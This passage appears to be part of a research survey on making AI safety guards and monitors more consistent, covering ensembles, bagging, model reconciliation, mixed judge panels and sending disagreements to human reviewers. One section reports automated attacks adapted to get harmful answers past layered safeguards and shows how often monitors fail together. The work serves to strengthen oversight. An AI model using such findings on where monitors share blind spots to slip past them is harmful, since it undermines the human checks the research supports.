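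Black and colleagues prove that, for any input, the ensemble has a probability of at most α of returning a label other than the majority label, the one most possible runs would give. If it abstains on at most a share β of inputs, it fails to return the majority label at most α + β of the time. Two ensembles can differ only if at least one of them fails to return the majority label, so they differ at most 2(α + β) of the time, including cases where one answers and the other abstains. With α = 5% and β = 3%, the bound is 16%.

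In practice, the ensembles did much better than the bound. Black and colleagues trained hundreds of models on each of seven datasets and compared random groups of them. The table shows the share of inputs on which at least two single models disagreed, followed by the ensembles' abstention rates.

| Dataset | Single models conflict | Ensemble of 10 abstains | Ensemble of 20 abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
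| German credit | 57.0% | 29.1% | 16.5% |
| Income | 8.7% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Seizures | 6.0% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| Warfarin dose | 9.8% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Taiwanese credit | 8.2% | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| Clothing photographs | 6.1% | 5.9% | 3.6% |
| Colon tissue images | 3.7% | 3.2% | 1.9% |

No two ensembles gave opposite labels to any test input, but they were hardly more accurate than single models. On the Taiwanese credit data, for example, single models averaged 82.0% accuracy and an ordinary vote of 20 models averaged 82.2%.

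Averaging over models also made explanations more consistent. On the German credit data, single models with similar accuracy shared, on average, fewer than two of their five most important input features, while the feature rankings from ensembles were more alike. A person who appeals a decision would then get reasons that depend less on the seed.

None of these datasets contains text, and contested texts may cause more abstentions. If 14% of runs dissent on a text, an ensemble of 10 would abstain 42% of the time and an ensemble of 20 about 5%. Running 20 large guards on every message would also take a lot of computation. Probes suit the method better because they need so little.

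The operator of a guard also needs a rule for abstentions. A live chatbot usually cannot wait for a human reviewer, so the application has to block or pass the message in the meantime. The ensemble can also be wrong when it does not abstain. If 95% of possible training runs miss a harmful message, a selective ensemble will almost always pass it without abstaining.

### Varying the training data as well

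An ensemble averages out only the kinds of randomness that vary among its members. If a developer retrains on new data, an ensemble whose members differ only in their seeds may change its decisions almost as much as a single model would.

Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, tested this on nine chemistry datasets, with tasks such as predicting whether a molecule enters the brain. They imitated a new training set with a bootstrap, a random sample of the original examples drawn with replacement. Such a sample contains about 63% of the original examples, some more than once. Depending on the dataset, two classifiers trained on different bootstraps differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but gave different labels to 8.0 to 21.8% of test molecules.

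Averaging five networks trained on the same bootstrap sample with different seeds changed the share of conflicting labels by less than one percentage point on eight of the nine datasets and lowered it by 4.6 points on the ninth. Averaging five networks that were each trained on their own bootstrap sample, a method called bagging, reduced conflict by 40 to 54% on every dataset without lowering accuracy.

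This is compatible with the results of Black and colleagues, because the selective ensembles in the table above differed only in their seeds, whereas Prastalo and Jablonka changed the training sample between ensembles. Black and colleagues' results are therefore more relevant to a developer who retrains on the same data, and Prastalo and Jablonka's are more relevant to one who has collected new examples.

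The comparison is also biased towards bagging. Five bootstraps together contain over 99% of the original examples, so two bagged ensembles train on almost the same data, whereas two seed ensembles each train on a different 63% of the original examples. Bagging might therefore reduce conflict less if the developer replaced the whole collection with new data.

Prastalo and Jablonka also propose training two networks together on different bootstraps, with a penalty whenever their outputs differ. With the same training compute as bagging two networks, this reduced conflict by a further 45% in the median dataset and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average. The penalty needs careful tuning for pretrained models, and most guards are pretrained. The penalty strength chosen for small networks cut a pretrained chemistry model's accuracy by 11 to 18 points, while a weaker penalty preserved accuracy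 and still reduced conflict.

On the three most imbalanced datasets, labels changed two to four times as often for molecules in the rarer class as for those in the more common class. In one of them, the rates were 25.1% for the rarer class and 8.2% for the other. If the same holds for harmful messages, an overall disagreement rate will understate how often retraining changes decisions on them.

### Changing the models until they agree

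*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) uses three methods to edit individual models' predictions and remove conflicts between them, whereas voting leaves the models unchanged.

Pairwise reconciliation starts with the two models that disagree most on the validation data. It collects the examples that one model scores clearly higher than the other does. It then shifts the scores of whichever model has the larger error on those examples towards the correct labels and the average of all the models, and keeps the change only if the error falls. On new inputs, it makes the same shift wherever these two models disagree in the same direction. It repeats this with other pairs until few conflicts remain.

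For example, suppose guard A gives a group of messages an average score of 0.7, guard B gives them 0.4, and 60% of the messages are harmful. The average over all guards is 0.55, and guard B has the larger error, so the method raises B's scores. With equal weight on the labels and the average, the increase is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) + 0.5 × (0.55 − 0.4) = 0.175, which brings B's average to 0.575.

Local patching corrects one model at a time. For each new input, it adjusts the model's score if most of the model's errors on similar validation examples are in the same direction. Outlier correction changes an example's label when the models, on average, confidently predict a different one.

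Haghighat and colleagues tested the methods on four tabular datasets of personal data, using 25 models of several types for each. Pairwise reconciliation alone reduced the rate of disagreement, defined as scores more than 0.05 apart, by 90.5 to 99.8%. It was slightly less accurate than averaging the original scores on one dataset and more accurate on the other three. But its predictions matched the labels of similar validation examples only 1 to 5% better, because it only changes predictions where models disagree and so leaves their shared biases in place. Local patching improved this match by 6 to 14%, though it lowered accuracy when used alone.

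Outlier correction would be risky for a guard because it can't distinguish a harmful message that every run misses from a harmless message wrongly labelled as harmful. Relabelling the harmful message as harmless would train the next guards to miss it too, so a person should check such labels before anyone changes them. Reconciliation also makes later agreement less informative, because the developer has adjusted the models to agree. An operator who wants to use disagreement as a warning would have to keep the original scores.

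### Differently built monitors

Runs that share a base model and training data are likely to make many of the same mistakes. Monitors with different designs might have fewer mistakes in common. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested this on seven safeguards for a small chat model, including an 8-billion-parameter guard model, two probes and a filter that looks for improbable text. They adapted an automated attack to each safeguard and measured how many of 100 requests got harmful answers.

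Any two safeguards can appear to fail together because some requests are easier to get answered than others. To measure this effect, Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the attack three times with no safeguard. The correlation between pairs of repeats in whether each request succeeded averaged 0.62 (range 0.56 to 0.66). The correlation between two safeguards' failures would have to be clearly higher than this to show that the safeguards themselves share weaknesses.

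None of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a correlation clearly above 0.62. Five exceeded it, but by at most 0.026, far less than the measurement uncertainty. Among the 15 pairs without the guard model, the average correlation was 0.585, and it fell to 0.171 after Alotaibi and Ahmed accounted for the difficulty of each request. A correlation near 0.62 is still far from independence, but the experiment could not attribute the shared failures to the particular pairing of safeguards.

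The six pairs that included the guard model had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.11, but these low values are almost no evidence of diversity. The guard model let through just 3% of attacks, while most of the other safeguards let through about 74%. For two rates that far apart, the highest possible correlation is about 0.10, so the correlation would be low even if the failures overlapped as much as possible. Against a second kind of attack, the guard model let through 19%.

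These correlations also cannot go into the formula for the joint miss rate, which requires both guards to judge the same message, because here each safeguard faced messages adapted to it. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore also attacked all the safeguards together. Wherever the measurement was precise enough to tell, more attacks succeeded than predicted from the separate results. Because any one safeguard could block a prompt, the full set also refused 83% of harmless test prompts, more than the predicted 60%.

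### Mixed and uniform panels

*HeteroGuard* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared panels of three language models that judge whether a chat model's answer is harmful. The mixed panels combined three different models from a pool of six, which allows 20 combinations. The uniform panel used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct three times. Both kinds of panel decided by majority vote, and a much larger language model supplied the reference labels. The table shows miss and false alarm rates for answers from five chat models. The mixed-panel figures are medians across the 20 combinations.

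| Chat model | Misses, mixed | Misses, uniform | False alarms, mixed | False alarms, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 56.4% | 50.4% | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| GLM-4-32B | 58.6% | 48.6% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| phi-4 | 78.4% | 69.4% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50.5% | 62.1% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 31.8% | 63.4% | 12.9% | 4.8% |

For every chat model, the typical mixed panel did better than the uniform one on one type of error and worse on the other. It raised fewer false alarms but missed more harmful answers on the two GLM models and phi-4, and the reverse was true on the two Qwen models. Chen and colleagues emphasise precision, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful. Mixing raised precision on the GLM models, made little difference to it on phi-4 and lowered it on the Qwen models. They conclude that mixed panels offer a wider choice of trade-offs.

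Mixing models can still help in individual cases. Three copies of Llama all judged one harmful story written by phi-4 to be safe, but in a mixed panel, the Qwen and Gemma judges outvoted Llama and flagged it.

The experiment cannot show whether a mixed panel is better than several training runs of one guard. The three copies of Llama had identical weights and differed only through random sampling, so they probably shared more errors than three retrained guards would. Mixing models changed the quality of the judges as well as their variety. Testing uniform panels of each of the other five models would help separate the effects of quality and variety.

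Evidence from outside safety also suggests that differently built models share many errors. In *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), pairwise correlations between five language models' failures on 500 calculation problems ranged from about 0.38 to 0.65. These are lower than the 0.75 for toxicity classifiers with different seeds, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. If two guards each missed 10% of harmful messages and their misses had a correlation between 0.38 and 0.65, then 4.4% to 6.9% of harmful messages would get past both.

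Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. An operator who adds weaker guards to a strong one and takes a majority vote could lose accuracy in the same way.

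### Sending disagreements to people

Disagreement can also help an operator decide which messages people should review. Chen and colleagues found that the probability of harm rose with each additional vote to flag, and rose most between one vote and two. They suggest monitoring answers with one vote, sending those with two to a stronger check, and reserving the strictest response for those flagged unanimously.

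Prastalo and Jablonka used disagreement to find the predictions that retraining is most likely to change. They ranked test molecules by how often ten retrained models disagreed on them. The top 30% of molecules accounted for 58 to 100% of all label changes, depending on the dataset. With only one extra model, the top 30% still accounted for 48 to 83%. A developer can therefore find many unstable decisions by training a guard once more. The top 10% ranked by disagreement also contained more of the label changes than the top 10% ranked by the uncertainty of a single model's scores, though by only 1 to 13 percentage points.

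An unstable decision can still be correct, and it may concern a comment that people find easy to judge. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) separates two reasons for asking a person to review a comment. People may disagree about it, or an automatic decision may be likely to cause a serious mistake.

A simple cost model shows that the comment that divides people most may not be the one that most needs a reviewer. Suppose leaving up a toxic comment costs 4 units, removing a harmless one costs 1, and a human review costs 0.6. If 20% of people consider a comment toxic, leaving it up has an expected cost of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and removing it costs 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so review is the cheapest option. If people split evenly, removal costs only 0.5, so the operator should remove the comment without a review.

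Yadav tested this on 142,658 comments, each labelled by several people. A cheap commercial model judged whether each comment was toxic and answered further questions about features such as threats and insults. The model's confidence in its toxicity judgement was no better than chance at identifying the comments that people disagreed about most, with an AUROC of 0.46. Its average uncertainty across six of the further questions was much better, with an AUROC of 0.75. However, confidence in the toxicity judgement was better at identifying serious mistakes. The further questions did not help with specialised toxicity classifiers, whose own confidence already reflected human disagreement.

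Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, instead used a panel to predict where people would disagree. They gave one language model five sets of instructions, each emphasising a different concern, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. On 1,000 social media comments, the split in the five votes predicted which comments were in the quarter with the most human disagreement, with an AUROC of 0.66. Also using the model's written reasons raised the AUROC to 0.72. Comments that drew similar reasons but opposite decisions from the panel were candidates for human review.

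All five members of that panel had the same weights, and Wawer and Chudziak warn that the members may share blind spots. Wawer and Chudziak's results and Yadav's also concern disagreement between people, so they do not show that retrained guards would disagree on the same comments as people do. Gomez and colleagues found that the two kinds of disagreement overlap only partly.

An alternative is to train a separate model to predict when a guard is wrong. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested such models on a kind of data they had not seen in training. A small model predicted whether the guard was right more accurately than the rule "always trust the guard", by 14.4 percentage points for Granite Guardian but only 1.2 points for GPT-OSS. The improvement was generally smaller for more accurate guards. Unlike reviewing disagreements, this approach can in principle find mistakes that several guards share,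 but it requires labeled examples of the guard's errors.

### Mistakes on which every model agrees

Reviewers who see only disagreements cannot find an error that all the models make. If they correctly labeled every ToxiGen text on which two runs disagreed, the error rate would fall from 16.6% to 13.2%, the share of texts that both runs got wrong. On DynaHate, it would fall from 41.9% to 37.7%.

When harm is rare, reviewers would also spend most of their time on harmless messages. Suppose again that 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful, and that two guards each miss 10% of these and falsely flag 2% of the rest. With a correlation of 0.75 for both kinds of error, the guards would disagree on about 97 harmless messages and four or five harmful ones. Both guards would miss another eight harmful messages, so no reviewer would see them.

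A reviewer could look for those eight in a random sample of the roughly 9,660 messages that both guards pass. The reviewer would have to read about 1,200 messages on average for every harmful one.
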